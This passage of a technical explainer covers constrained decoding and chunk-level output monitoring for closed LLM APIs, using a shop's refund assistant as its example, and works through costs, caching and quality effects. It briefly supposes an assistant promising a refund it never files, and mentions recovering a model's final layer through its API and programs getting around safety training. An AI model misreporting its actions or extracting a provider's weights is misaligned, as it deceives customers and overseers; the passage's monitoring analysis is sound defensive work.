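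Hooks are for organisations on the Claude Enterprise plan, and API customers can't use them. The shop loses little, because its own program already sits between its customers and the model. Hooks are meant for companies whose employees use Anthropic's apps directly, with no such program in between.

### Sending a schema for the provider to enforce

With structured outputs, the provider runs the constrained decoding. For Claude, the client sends a JSON schema that sets the constraints. Anthropic's *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) introduced the feature in beta in November 2025. The feature has two forms. JSON outputs constrain the model's reply, and strict tool use constrains the names and arguments of its tool calls.

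The shop could send this schema for refund requests:

```
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "order_id": {"type": "string", "pattern": "^#W\\d+$"},
    "amount":   {"type": "number"},
    "reason":   {"type": "string",
                 "enum": ["damaged", "wrong item", "late"]}
  },
  "required": ["order_id", "amount", "reason"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The model then can't leave out the amount, add a remark after the closing brace or give a fourth reason. It can still output a refund amount of minus five dollars or five million, because, according to Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, the API does not support minimum and maximum values. Most of the company's client libraries work around this by removing the unsupported limit from the schema and mentioning it in the field's description, where the model can read it. In some cases they also check the finished response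 against the original schema. In those cases, a refund request is constrained by a mask on the server and then checked on the client.

The API also rejects recursive schemas, in which an object can contain another object of its own kind, so every legal output has a fixed maximum depth. The rules are therefore simpler than full JSON, and a finite automaton could in principle enforce them. This means the stricter mask by Dang and colleagues, which guarantees that an answer fits its token limit, could work here too.

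A schema can enforce some rules on content if the client knows the permitted values in advance. After confirming the customer's identity, the shop could list that customer's order numbers as the only legal values of `order_id`, so the model could not request a refund for anyone else's order. But the server would then have to compile a new schema for each customer. The server also stores schemas separately from the conversation, without the protections that health data in messages receives, so Anthropic forbids putting health data in schemas.

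Compiling a new schema delays the first request that uses it. Anthropic keeps the compiled grammar for 24 hours after its last use and stops compiling after 180 seconds. AWS's *Get validated JSON results from models* says that a new schema may take up to a few minutes to compile on Amazon Bedrock. To keep grammars small, Anthropic allows at most 20 strict tools, 24 optional fields and 16 fields with alternative types per request. Each optional field roughly doubles part of the grammar, so making every field required shortens the delay.

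The guarantee lapses in three documented cases:

- The model or a safety filter refuses the request. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that several models have classifiers that can decline a request, and that the refusal arrives as a normal response. The shop's program has to read the stop reason before it tries to parse the text.
- The answer reaches its token limit and breaks off, as in the earlier refund request with no closing brace.
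- A value from a fixed list comes back with different capital letters. The model might return "wrong Item", and no error or special stop reason would mark the difference, so the program should ignore case when it compares values.

Strict tool use also guarantees only the form of a call, not that the model will make one. Clients used to be able to force a tool call, but Anthropic ended this with Fable 5.1 in September 2026, and Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 also reject forced calls. An assistant can promise a refund and never file the request, even if every piece of its text satisfies the constraints. A monitor would catch this with an "eventually" rule, which requires the request to follow the promise at some point.

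Anthropic's API accepts only a JSON schema as an output format, and the schema's patterns for text fields allow only simple regular expressions. A developer who wants Claude to write valid SQL can therefore constrain the JSON object around the query but not the query itself. OpenAI's structured outputs also take a JSON schema, which the server enforces through a context-free grammar, according to the unofficial study notes *Seven Mental · 心智七篇*. With GPT-5, in August 2025, OpenAI also began to let developers supply their own grammar for a tool's input, so a client could have a closed model write in a small query language. Neither company lets a client run its own checker inside the decoding loop, so clients cannot enforce rules on types or the order of events during generation.

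### Why providers withhold access

Anthropic says it encrypts reasoning and checks for edits to prevent distillation, in which one company trains its model on the output of another's. The company's help-centre article describes campaigns that use thousands of fake accounts and especially target the model's reasoning. Models trained this way can gain abilities without the original developer's safeguards against uses such as cyberattacks. These campaigns often change earlier turns of a conversation. Anthropic accepts that developers also have good reasons to edit conversations, and it applied the rule to new accounts first because most of the abuse came from them. It is also protecting its business, since a successful copy would compete with Claude.

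The same concern applies to probabilities. A sampled token is the result of one draw, while the full distribution gives the probability of every alternative, so returning it would make each response more useful to someone training a copy. Probabilities can also reveal details of the model itself. In 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used the ordinary API to recover the final layer of two small OpenAI models for less than $20, and OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to make this harder.

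These arguments are better reasons for hiding the logits than for refusing rules from clients. A client that sends a schema changes which tokens are legal without seeing any probabilities. A provider that already runs JSON grammars could accept other grammars without revealing much more, although it would have to protect its servers from those that take too long to compile.

The release notes give no reason for the restrictions on sampling settings, but watermarking may be part of it. A watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's choice of words that lets software recognise its text, and a client that changes how words are drawn could weaken that pattern. Anthropic notes that text from Sonnet 4.6 might lack the company's watermark if the client used non-default sampling settings.

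Hiding token probabilities and disallowing prefill make a model harder for outside researchers and auditors to test. Suppose that at some point in an answer, a model has a 0.1% chance of choosing a token that starts a forbidden disclosure. A researcher with access to the distribution could read this probability after running the model once, while one with access only to text would need about 3,000 samples from that point for a 95% chance of seeing the token at least once. Without prefill, the researcher also can't start the model from that point and has to wait for it to get there.

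On Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, a thinking block works only in the account that produced it or in a linked one. If an independent auditor tries to reconstruct a decision by replaying the shop's logs from an unlinked account, the API drops the earlier reasoning without returning an error. The model then answers from the visible text alone and may decide differently than it did for the customer.

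## Data traffic, round trips and token charges

Even if a provider returned the probability of every token, a client that masked tokens itself would have to download a lot of data, wait for the network at every step and pay for the same text many times. Checking larger chunks reduces the data, waiting and charges, but when a long chunk fails, the model has more to rewrite.

### Four ways to produce one answer

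Suppose the shop's assistant reads a 2,000-token prompt and writes a 1,000-token answer. The shop could apply a mask itself at every token, or check the answer in 100-token chunks and have the model resume after each one. It could also watch a single stream that it can only stop, or send a schema and let the provider apply the constraint.

Client-side masking requires the full probability distribution at every step. In *Serve Programs, Not Prompts*, Gim and Zhong (2025) estimate that this takes about 200 KB per token for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens with 16-bit probabilities. The shop would therefore download 200 MB to produce 1,000 tokens, or about 4 KB of text. The table assumes four bytes of text per token, 50 milliseconds per round trip and an answer that never breaks the rule.

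| Arrangement | Sent to the provider | Sent back | Calls | Time on round trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client masks every token | 10 MB | 200 MB | 1,000 | 50 s |
| Client checks 100-token chunks and resumes | 98 KB | 4 KB | 10 | 0.5 s |
| Client watches one stream | 8 KB | 4 KB | 1 | 0.05 s |
| Provider applies the constraint | 8 KB and a schema | 4 KB | 1 | 0.05 s |

At 50 tokens a second, the model needs 20 seconds to write the answer. Masking every token adds 50 seconds of round trips, and downloading 200 MB over a 100-megabit connection adds another 16, so the customer would wait almost a minute and a half. The delay could be longer, because each call may also queue at the provider.

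With 100-token chunks, the network hardly matters. Checks on tool calls add no round trips at all, since the model stops there anyway.

### Paying for the same text again

Each new call has to include the prompt and the part of the answer that the client has already accepted, and the provider charges for both as input. With a prompt of $P$ tokens, an answer of $n$ tokens and chunks of $k$ tokens, the total input is

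$$\frac{nP}{k} + \frac{n(n-k)}{2k}$$

The first term counts the prompt once per call, and the second counts the answer so far, which is resent with each call. For a fixed chunk length, the second term grows with the square of the answer's length. One call per token comes to 2,499,500 input tokens, one call per 100 tokens comes to 24,500, and a single call for the whole answer uses 2,000.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At those rates the answer would cost $20.04 with one call per token, $0.24 with 100-token chunks and $0.06 with a single call. These figures only indicate the scale, because the example assumes prefix continuation, which Fable 5.2 does not allow. They also leave out reasoning tokens, which a model might produce again on every call.

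### The logit-bias workaround

A client can mask tokens without downloading any probabilities if the API accepts a bias on chosen tokens. At one bit per token, a mask for a vocabulary of 100,000 takes 12.5 KB, a sixteenth the size of the distribution. *Sketch-Guided Constrained Decoding for Boosting Blackbox Large Language Models without Logit Access* (Geng, Döner and colleagues, 2024) describes this as write access to the logits without read access. Of the models used in the paper, GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Google's PaLM 2 accepted a bias and Claude 2.1 did not.

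Because the bias stays fixed throughout a call, the client must request one token at a time. Each call contains the prompt, the answer so far and a large negative bias on every token illegal at that step. If the API accepts a bias on enough tokens, each token is sampled from the same distribution as under an ordinary mask. The client still pays for 2,499,500 input tokens in the example, and Geng and colleagues call the approach prohibitively expensive.

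Speculation reduces the number of calls. The client lets the model write freely, keeps everything before the first illegal token, and uses the bias only to replace that token. If the 1,000-token answer needed ten corrections, this would take about 21 calls, with one to start and two for each correction (a one-token call and a continuation). Geng and colleagues warn that the cost can remain high when the constraints are complex, because the model then needs more corrections. Their method avoids repeated calls by having a small local model rewrite the closed model's draft under constraints.

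### Prompt caching

Much of the cost of repeated calls comes from processing text that the server has already processed. For each token, a model computes internal values that depend only on that token and the text before it. The server can store these values and reuse them in a later request that begins with exactly the same text. Providers sell this as prompt caching.

According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, storing text for Fable 5.2 costs $10 per million tokens, slightly more than ordinary input, and reading it back costs $0.20. An entry lasts five minutes by default, and each use renews it at no extra charge.

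| Calls | No caching | Only the prompt cached | Prompt and partial answer cached |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per token | $20.04 | $4.46 | $0.57 |
| One per 100 tokens | $0.24 | $0.10 | $0.07 |

Whether a client gets the figures in the last column depends on how the API divides text into blocks. Anthropic's cache stores an entry only at the end of a block that the client has marked, and any change within the block produces a different entry. A partial answer kept in one growing block would never match its earlier version, so the client would pay the ordinary input price for it on every call, as in the middle column. Putting each accepted chunk in its own block might solve this, because the server looks back over up to 20 positions for an earlier entry.

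The size of the cache discount matters as much as the layout. At Fable 5's prices, which included $1 per million tokens for cache reads, the fully cached version with one call per token would have cost $2.58. Anthropic cut the price of cache reads to $0.25 with Fable 5.1 in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the same prices as Fable 5, so the example would also cost $2.58 there.

Repeated calls are far cheaper on some APIs that do allow prefix continuation. DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* lists the feature in beta, and its lowest off-peak prices are $0.22 per million input tokens, $0.007 for cached input and $0.66 for output. One call per token would cost $0.55 without caching and about two cents if the cache covered all the repeated text. With 100-token chunks, the answer would cost less than a cent with or without caching. At these prices, the 50 seconds of round trips should concern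 a developer more than the token charges.

Prompts below a minimum length get no discount. The minimum is 512 tokens for Fable 5.2 and, according to OpenAI, 1,024 for GPT-5.6 and later models. Anthropic's API processes prompts below its minimum at the ordinary price without returning an error.

A monitor's own interventions can also invalidate the cache. If the shop's program adds a reminder to the system prompt in the middle of a 50,000-token conversation, everything after the change must be cached again. That costs about $0.50, compared with one cent for reading the old entry. Editing the list of tools has the same effect. A reminder that applies only to the current turn, added at the end of the conversation, leaves the cache intact.

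A new cache entry becomes available only once the first response has started. When a monitor asks for several alternatives, as TRAC's "best of five" does, a client that sends all five requests together may pay the full price five times. It should send one, wait for the first words, and then send the other four.

### The cost of rejected chunks

The figures so far assume that every chunk passes. Suppose instead that each token breaks the rule with probability $p$, independently of the others. A chunk of $k$ tokens passes with probability $(1-p)^k$, so by the $1/a$ rule for resampling it takes

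$$(1-p)^{-k}$$

attempts on average. If one token in 1,000 breaks the rule, a 100-token chunk takes 1.1 attempts and a 1,000-token chunk takes 2.7. If one token in 100 does, a 1,000-token chunk takes about 23,000.

A client that can only stop the stream has to treat the whole answer as one chunk. Stopping at the first violation still saves the remaining tokens of a failed attempt, if the provider then stops generating and charging. At one violation per 1,000 tokens, this reduces the average output from 2,720 tokens to 1,720. The table gives the average cost of one acceptable answer at Fable 5.2's prices.

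| Arrangement | No violations | 1 token in 1,000 | 1 token in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stream, start over after a violation | $0.06 | $0.11 | $463 |
| 100-token chunks, no caching | $0.24 | $0.26 | $0.64 |
| 100-token chunks, all repeated text cached | $0.07 | $0.08 | $0.15 |

Starting over is cheaper than resuming without a cache when violations are rare, but when they are common it costs $463, or $102 with the prompt cached. In practice, a client would reach its attempt limit and use its fallback long before spending that much. If the provider can enforce the rule itself, the answer costs $0.06 in all three cases.

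### The cheapest chunk length

The cheapest chunk length is neither very short nor very long, because short chunks require more paid calls and long ones mean paying for more rejected text. The following calculation is a simple model, not a published result.

Let each call have a fixed cost equal to that of generating $c$ tokens. An attempt at a chunk then costs $k + c$. With $\lambda = -\ln(1-p)$, the average number of attempts is $e^{\lambda k}$, and the cost per accepted token is

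$$f(k) = \frac{(k + c)\,e^{\lambda k}}{k}$$

The minimum lies where the derivative of $\ln f(k)$ is zero:

$$\frac{1}{k+c} + \lambda - \frac{1}{k} = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad k^2 + ck = \frac{c}{\lambda}$$

For $c = 50$ and $p = 0.001$, the cheapest chunk length is about 200 tokens, and any length between 100 and 400 costs at most 10% more. At 1,000 tokens the cost is 87% above the minimum, and at 10 tokens it is about four times the minimum. If violations are ten times as frequent, the cheapest length falls to about 50 tokens.

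Caching greatly reduces $c$. In the example, the average call re-reads about 2,500 tokens. At Fable 5.2's prices, this costs as much as 500 output tokens without caching and 12.5 when all the re-read tokens are cached. With $p = 0.001$, the cheapest chunk length is therefore about 500 tokens without caching and 106 with it.

The same formula can minimise time instead of money. If the client spends 50 milliseconds on the network and 0.3 seconds on a check, the model could have written 17.5 tokens in that time, and the fastest chunk length is about 124 tokens.

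Real violations are unlikely to be independent and may come in runs. Once the assistant starts reading out an address, for example, the next dozen tokens all belong to the same violation. If bad tokens come in runs of ten, a rate of one bad token in 1,000 spoils only about 1% of 100-token chunks, compared with almost 10% if they are scattered. Longer chunks then work better than the formula predicts.

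Variation between conversations has the opposite effect. Suppose that 99 conversations in 100 never break the rule, while in the hundredth the customer keeps demanding something forbidden and one token in ten is bad. The overall rate is still one in 1,000, but the average number of attempts at a 100-token chunk rises from 1.1 to 377, nearly all of them in that one conversation. A shop should check how its rejections are distributed before choosing a chunk length, and set the attempt limit with the difficult conversations in mind.

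The model also ignores the extra false alarms that short chunks cause under rules on content, each of which costs another attempt.

### Checking prefixes and backtracking

*On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies how much work checking unfinished text can save. It counts one query for each token the model generates. Its ideal verifier is sound and complete in the sense of *ChopChop*, so it accepts exactly the prefixes that can be completed.

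In the simplest example, a model writes $D$ random bits and the only legal answer is all zeros. Writing complete answers until one passes takes $2^D \times D$ queries on average, while checking each bit and redrawing the bad ones takes $2D$. For 20 bits, that is nearly 21 million queries against 40. By the same argument, checking chunks of $k$ bits takes $D \times 2^k$ queries, so five-bit chunks would need 640 and still achieve most of the saving.

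They also prove that some tasks are hard for a client without such a verifier, in two different ways. In one construction, the rule requires an even number of ones. The model writes random bits, then chooses the last bit to make the number of ones odd, except after one secret sequence, when it makes the number even. A client can find that sequence only by trying different ones, and the number of queries it needs doubles with each extra bit. A prefix verifier would not help, because it checks only whether a prefix can be completed to an even total, which is always possible, and not whether the model would complete it that way.

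In the other construction, the task is to select numbers that add up to a given total. This is the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. An ideal prefix verifier would make generation easy, but it would have to solve this hard problem itself. The slow solver in *AGDecode* is a practical example of work moving from the model to the check.

Even a perfect verifier changes the relative probabilities of legal answers, as a mask does. If the rule is "at least one zero", checking every bit makes the string that is all ones except for a final zero twice as likely as any other legal answer.

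When a check fails, resampling only the last token often doesn't fix the problem, because the mistake started earlier. Botta and colleagues therefore tested backtracking. After a rejection, the program erases the last few tokens, replaces them with the model's most probable choices, and continues sampling. A quota limits how often it may backtrack.

They first trained a small model to write balanced brackets and collected prefixes that it had continued incorrectly. Continuing normally from these prefixes succeeded 33% of the time. Going back one token raised this to 37%, and going back eight raised it to 79%. The success rate was 92% when a trained verifier decided when to go back, with a limit of four times and six tokens each time.

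In a more realistic test, CodeLlama wrote test cases for a short Python function. The researchers requested 800 cases per run and counted the distinct, correct ones. They compared backtracking with a chunk-level method, in which the model writes several versions of each line and a verifier picks the best.

| Method | Correct and distinct | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 66.0% | 38,231 |
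| Backtracking, at most four times per answer | 71.4% | 39,443 |
| Best of 2 versions per line | 68.4% | 39,364 |
| Best of 4 versions per line | 62.3% | 65,496 |
| Best of 8 versions per line | 55.9% | 122,933 |

Backtracking used only 3% more tokens than ordinary sampling. Its lead over the best of two is smaller than the standard error of the best-of-two result (3.8 percentage points over five runs), so it is weak evidence that backtracking is better. The decline with four and eight versions is clearer, and it means a client can pay three times as much for chunk-level selection and get a worse result. But the task rewards variety, so the decline may not apply to a refund request with one right answer.

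A client of a closed model couldn't use the trained verifier, which reads CodeLlama's internal values, but a rule-based checker that needs only the text did equally well, at 71.9%. The client could also skip inserting the most probable tokens, which requires control of the temperature, because leaving out that step lowered the result only to 71.1%. The client would still need an API that lets the model continue from a given prefix.

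Botta and colleagues count generated tokens partly because providers charge for them. But their count leaves out the charge for reprocessing the prefix, which was by far the largest item in the one-call-per-token example. A client that checks the text as it streams in and makes a new call only to backtrack needs four extra calls for four corrections. Making a new call for every token can produce a very large bill even with a small number of queries.

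### Sending the rule as a program

The traffic disappears if the client's program runs on the same server as the model. Gim and Zhong propose that clients send programs instead of prompts, and they describe a system called Symphony that would run them.

A program in Symphony controls the generation loop. It calls `pred` with some tokens and a reference to the stored values for the earlier text. The server runs the model and returns the probabilities for the next token. The program then applies its own mask, draws a token and calls `pred` again. The 200 KB of probabilities stay in the provider's data centre, and the client receives only the finished text.

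This would also avoid processing the prompt again after a rejected chunk. A program can copy the stored values at any point, so it could keep a copy from the end of the last accepted sentence and resume there. It could also run some tools on the server, which would avoid a round trip to the client for each of those tool calls.

Evidence on speed is limited. Gim and Zhong simulated a service that answers questions from 100 documents, where a program kept the stored values for the 20 most popular ones. The service handled up to seven times as many requests as vLLM, a standard system for running models. The simulation did not test constraints on the output. All its programs were identical and started and finished together, so it left out much of the scheduling overhead. On a real server, programs would call the model at irregular times, which makes it harder to process many customers' requests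 in one GPU pass. A slow rule checker could also leave expensive hardware idle.

For the provider, security is the bigger obstacle. Unlike a prompt, a program is code that runs alongside other customers' programs. Gim and Zhong warn that a program might use up the server's resources, get around the model's safety training, or work out the model's parameters from the probabilities. They recommend isolating each program in a sandbox, metering what it uses and restricting what it can access. A narrower interface could hide the probabilities and let a program return only a mask, which would be enough to enforce grammars, type checks and rules about order.

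The shop would have to trust the provider in return, because its lookup rule depends on customer records stored on the shop's own computers. Either the shop copies these records to the provider, or the program contacts the shop during generation. If the program contacts the shop only when the assistant tries to look up an order, this takes one round trip per tool call, the same as an ordinary client-side check.

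## How each method affects the quality of the output

Structured outputs are the cheapest way for the shop to get refund requests that its software can read, but a readable request can still give the wrong reason. Masking can make such errors more common than necessary because a mask records only whether a token can lead to a valid answer, not how likely the model is to reach one. A chunk-level monitor distorts the output less when its chunks are long, but it reduces quality in other ways.

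### How masking shifts the odds between valid answers

The shop's schema allows three reasons for a refund: "damaged", "wrong item" and "late". Suppose a customer ordered a white lamp and received a black one. Left to itself, the model would probably write "lamp is the wrong colour", which the schema forbids. Its first token is `la` with probability 0.9 and `wrong` with probability 0.1. After `la`, it has a 1% chance of writing `te`, which gives "late", and a 99% chance of writing something illegal. After `wrong`, it always writes "wrong item". (The numbers are made up, and the calculations from them are an original illustration, not a published result.)

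The usual ideal for constrained output is the model's own distribution restricted to valid answers. It removes everything illegal and leaves the rest in its old proportions. Here "late" has a probability of 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 and "wrong item" has 0.1, so the ideal share of "late" is

$$\frac{0.009}{0.009 + 0.1} \approx 8.3\%$$

With masking, the model answers `late` 90% of the time. Both first tokens can lead to a legal answer, so the mask allows both in their original proportions. Once the model has written `la`, only `te` is legal, so the mask raises its probability from 1% to 100%. The shop records the wrong reason in those cases, and its software can't detect the error. Without the mask, 89% of the answers would have been illegal, but the shop would have noticed.

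A client can sample from the ideal distribution without seeing any probabilities by letting the model write whole answers and discarding the illegal ones. Each answer is legal with probability 0.109, so the client needs about 9.2 attempts on average to get one it can accept. Of the accepted answers, 8.3% are "late".

Checking smaller pieces reintroduces the error. If the program checks after the first token, `la` passes because nothing is wrong yet. The program then resamples only the ending, which takes 100 attempts on average after `la`, and the answer is again "late" 90% of the time.

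In general, if the program checks an answer in $m$ chunks and has unlimited attempts, the answer's final probability is

$$q(\text{answer}) = \frac{p(\text{answer})}{a_1 \times a_2 \times \dots \times a_m}$$

where $a_j$ is the share of the model's possible chunks that would pass at point $j$, given the text accepted so far. With a single chunk, every answer has the same $a_1$, so the proportions stay as they were. With several chunks, the later values depend on how the answer began. After `la` only 1% of endings pass, and dividing by 0.01 makes "late" a hundred times as likely. When each chunk is one token, the $a_j$ are the $Z$ values of ordinary masking.

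Chunk length therefore moves the result between the two extremes. Suppose both answers are three tokens long, and after `la` the model has a 10% chance of writing each of the two remaining tokens of "late".

| Method | Share of "late" | Average tokens generated |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 90% | 3 |
| One-token chunks, resampled | 90% | 19.2 |
| Two-token chunks, resampled | 47% | 15.8 |
| Whole answers, resampled | 8.3% | 27.5 |

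Chunk-level monitoring avoids the distortion when a chunk includes both the bad start and its consequence. A sentence-level monitor therefore works if both occur within one sentence, but not if an acceptable first sentence makes a forbidden second one likely.

A limit on attempts also changes the result. Suppose the program checks after the first token, allows eight attempts at the ending and starts over if they all fail. After `la`, at least one of the eight attempts succeeds 7.7% of the time, so most bad starts end in a restart, and the share of "late" falls from 90% to 41%. If the program sent a fixed message instead of starting over, 83% of requests would get that message.

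### Repairs that use token probabilities

*Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) identified this distortion and defined the task of removing it. To sample from the ideal distribution one token at a time, the software would have to multiply each token's probability by the chance that the model, continuing freely after that token, would end with a valid answer. In the lamp example, that chance is 0.01 after `la` and 1 after `wrong`. A mask replaces every chance above zero with 1. The software generally can't compute the exact chance because it depends on all the ways the model might continue.

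In one demonstration, Mixtral was asked for a binary string ending in 1 and produced one about 90% of the time. When masking enforced a grammar that allowed only `00000` or any five-digit binary string starting with 1, only 30% of the strings ended in 1. The model was about equally likely to start with 0 or 1, and once it had written a 0, the grammar forced it to write four more zeros.

Their repair, ASAp, learns from earlier samples. The first sample comes from ordinary masking, but the software records how much probability the mask removed at each step and uses this to lower the weight it gives the same opening next time. In the lamp example, one "late" corrects the weight of `la` for every later sample. The first sample still has the full distortion, so ASAp doesn't help someone who needs only one.

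ASAp can also converge slowly. Park and colleagues drew 2,000 samples for each of 36 tasks with Mistral 7B. On one program-writing task, 1,588 of the ASAp samples were correct, compared with 12 under masking. On another, where ASAp converged slowly, 69 of its samples were correct, compared with 363 under masking. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) explains that ASAp works well when a few errors account for most of the illegal probability. Otherwise it has to encounter each error separately, and the number of possible errors grows exponentially with the length of the text. According to *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025), ASAp can need thousands of samples before it starts to converge.

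*Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) avoids the biased early samples by returning to whole-answer rejection and making it more efficient. The model writes an answer without a mask. At every position, the software works out which next tokens would have been illegal and stores them in a tree. If the answer is illegal, the software discards it. Before the next attempt, it subtracts the probability of everything stored in the tree, so the model can't repeat a known error and the legal answers keep their relative probabilities.

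In the lamp example, the first attempt succeeds 10.9% of the time. If it fails, the software finds that 99% of the probability after `la` goes to invalid continuations, and it cuts the weight of `la` from 0.9 to 0.009. The second attempt then always succeeds, so the method takes 1.9 attempts on average instead of 9.2. Parys and colleagues prove that every accepted answer, including the first, follows the ideal distribution.

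In a test of the CARS method, Llama 3.1 8B translated 1,034 questions into database queries. A query counted as correct if it returned the right results.

| Method | Correct queries | Attempts per query |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 52.5% | 1.00 |
| Plain rejection of whole queries | 57.6% | 2.06 |
| CARS | 57.8% | 1.11 |

Plain rejection, in the middle row, is the most useful method for a client of a closed model because it needs only text. It avoided the accuracy loss from masking but generated about twice as much output. CARS generates less, but it has to read and change the model's probabilities.

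Plain rejection is much less practical when the model rarely writes anything legal. One experiment required 100 valid XML files for testing software that reads XML. When the prompt left out the grammar, plain rejection did not produce them within 2,000 attempts, whereas CARS needed 440. The CARS files also exercised about 7,985 lines of the software's code, compared with 7,115 for files written under masking, which suggests that masking had reduced the variety of the files. However, CARS could not produce 100 valid database test scripts with any of the Qwen models within 2,000 attempts when the prompt included the grammar. CARS struggles most when errors appear late in the text and each one follows a different beginning, because a failed attempt then rules out very little.

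A grammar also fails to catch many errors that matter. Kim, Berg-Kirkpatrick and D'Antoni (2026), in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models*, combined CARS with filters, which are short Python functions that recognise a particular model's typical mistakes. They sampled outputs, used a compiler or another checker to find the bad ones, and had GPT-5.4-mini write filters that would catch similar errors from only the beginning of a text. One filter rejects any program that uses one of three nonexistent operators, a mistake Qwen2.5-7B often made. They kept a filter only if it caught real errors and rejected none of the valid samples they had collected.

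With these filters, the share of Qwen2.5-1.5B's TypeScript programs that compiled rose from 16% to 70%. The model also solved 29 of 50 problems, up from 16, within ten tries, so it was not just writing trivial programs that compile. But it generated about ten times as many tokens per program. Llama 3.1 8B generated five times as many, partly because it often added explanations after a finished program, and each such error meant discarding the whole text. For summaries of conversations that had to leave out private data, the average increase in tokens was 26.5%.

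Following the model's distribution more closely helps only if the model gives good outputs high probability. *GrammarRL* (2026) compares greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, with several methods that draw ten samples and reweight them. On the Gloss task, none of the sampling methods did meaningfully better than greedy decoding, which scored 0.339, and one scored 0.236. Training a one-billion-parameter model to work within the grammar raised the score to about 0.55 in a single pass. Such training requires access to the weights, so a client of a closed model can't use it.

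### Whether a required format harms reasoning

Researchers and developers also disagree about whether models reason worse when they have to follow a format. *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) reviews the history of this dispute. In 2024, Tam and colleagues reported in *Let Me Speak Freely?* that models solved fewer problems when they had to reason inside a JSON schema than in ordinary prose. The company dottxt, which develops the Outlines engine, replied that the comparison was unfair. In 2026, Lee and colleagues argued in *The Format Tax* that the loss comes mainly from asking for a format in the prompt, not from the mask.

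Some of the early losses in quality came from badly built masks. Beurer-Kellner, Fischer and Vechev (2024), in *Guiding LLMs The Right Way*, studied tokens that cross from one grammar symbol into the next. When a model writes JSON, its most likely next token may contain both a space and an opening quotation mark. A naive mask allows only tokens that fit inside one symbol, so the model has to write the same structure with unusual tokens, such as a tab and then a separate quotation mark. The result is still valid JSON, but it differs from what the model would normally write, which makes its later predictions worse.

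The DOMINO engine allows every token that the grammar permits, including tokens that span more than one of the grammar's symbols. Its developers compared it with other methods on 400 school mathematics problems, which Mistral 7B had to answer in JSON after seeing five examples.

| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No constraint | 41.5% |
| Naive mask | 30.8% |
| Guidance, fixed template | 34.5% |
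| llama.cpp grammar | 37.5% |
| Guidance, flexible spacing | 40.3% |
| DOMINO | 41.8% |

With 400 problems, a gap of two or three points could be chance, but a drop of almost eleven is too large to be. A version of DOMINO that allowed only some of the crossing tokens scored 10%, so a partial fix can be worse than none. DOMINO also generated text 1.77 times as fast as the unconstrained model because it could guess predictable parts of the format in advance. Clients can't inspect the engine behind a provider's structured outputs, but they can compare results on the same test questions with and without the schema.

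Even a perfect mask harms the output if it leaves the model no room to reason. *CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical argument for this. A model with a fixed number of layers can do only a limited amount of computation per token, so if the only legal answers are "yes" and "no", it has to do all its work in one step. In one step it can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class solvable by certain shallow circuits. Most theorists believe this class excludes the problem of deciding whether a directed graph has a path from one point to another. A suitable model that can write intermediate steps could solve that problem by working through the graph.

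The proof covers only grammars with a finite set of answers. It applies equally to an unconstrained model that answers immediately, so the limit comes from the lack of intermediate steps, not from the mask.

CRANE addresses this problem by switching the mask on and off. The model reasons freely until it writes an opening marker such as `<<`. The software then enforces the grammar until the closing marker, after which the model can resume reasoning. Banerjee and colleagues tested this on word problems with variables in place of numbers, so each answer was a formula. The table gives the percentage of correct formulas for four of the nine models they tested.

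| Model | Direct answer, no mask | Direct answer, mask | Reasoning, no mask | CRANE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27 | 29 | 29 | 38 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 12 | 13 | 21 | 31 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 42 | 42 | 42 | 45 |
| QwQ-32B | 37 | 38 | 43 | 46 |

Comparing the first two columns isolates the effect of the mask. It improved direct answers for seven of the nine models, made no difference for one, and lowered the score of one by a point. Reasoning helped most models more than the mask did, and CRANE did best for all nine. Part of its advantage came from fixing syntax errors. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B reasoned without a mask, 18% of its formulas were invalid, compared with 6% under CRANE.

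CRANE requires access to the logits. The provider of a closed reasoning model can get a similar effect by leaving the reasoning unconstrained and applying the schema only to the answer.

Nguyen and colleagues designed their experiments, published in October 2026, to separate the effect of the mask from that of the prompt. Ten open models with between 1.7 and 27 billion parameters solved the tasks, and an eleventh, Qwen3-32B, only extracted answers from their reasoning. The tasks were school mathematics, competition mathematics, and joining the last letters of four or eight names. Some prompts asked for the reasoning and the answer in one JSON object, and others asked for free reasoning followed by a short JSON answer. The researchers ran each prompt with and without a mask. The table gives accuracy in per cent for four models on the letter-joining task with four names.

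| Model | All in JSON, no mask | All in JSON, mask | Free reasoning first, no mask | Free reasoning first, mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0 | 2.0 | 53.6 | 71.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0 | 43.8 | 42.5 | 56.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 75.6 | 79.6 | 72.0 | 76.4 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 90.4 | 93.3 | 93.9 | 95.7 |

With the prompt held fixed, the mask helped every model in the table. The requested format changed Llama 3 8B's score by a large amount but Qwen3.5 27B's by only a few points, and Qwen3 8B did better with everything in JSON. Comparing masked JSON with unmasked prose would have made the mask look responsible for all of Llama's gap.

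The zeros need careful interpretation because the researchers counted an answer as wrong if it did not match the requested format exactly, even if it was correct JSON inside a Markdown code block or came after a page of sound reasoning. Many real clients would accept the code block, so the mask would help them less. The mask may also do harm that this scoring hides. It prevents a model from ignoring the instruction and reasoning in prose first, which might have led it to the right answer, but a response with that prose scores zero even if its answer is right.

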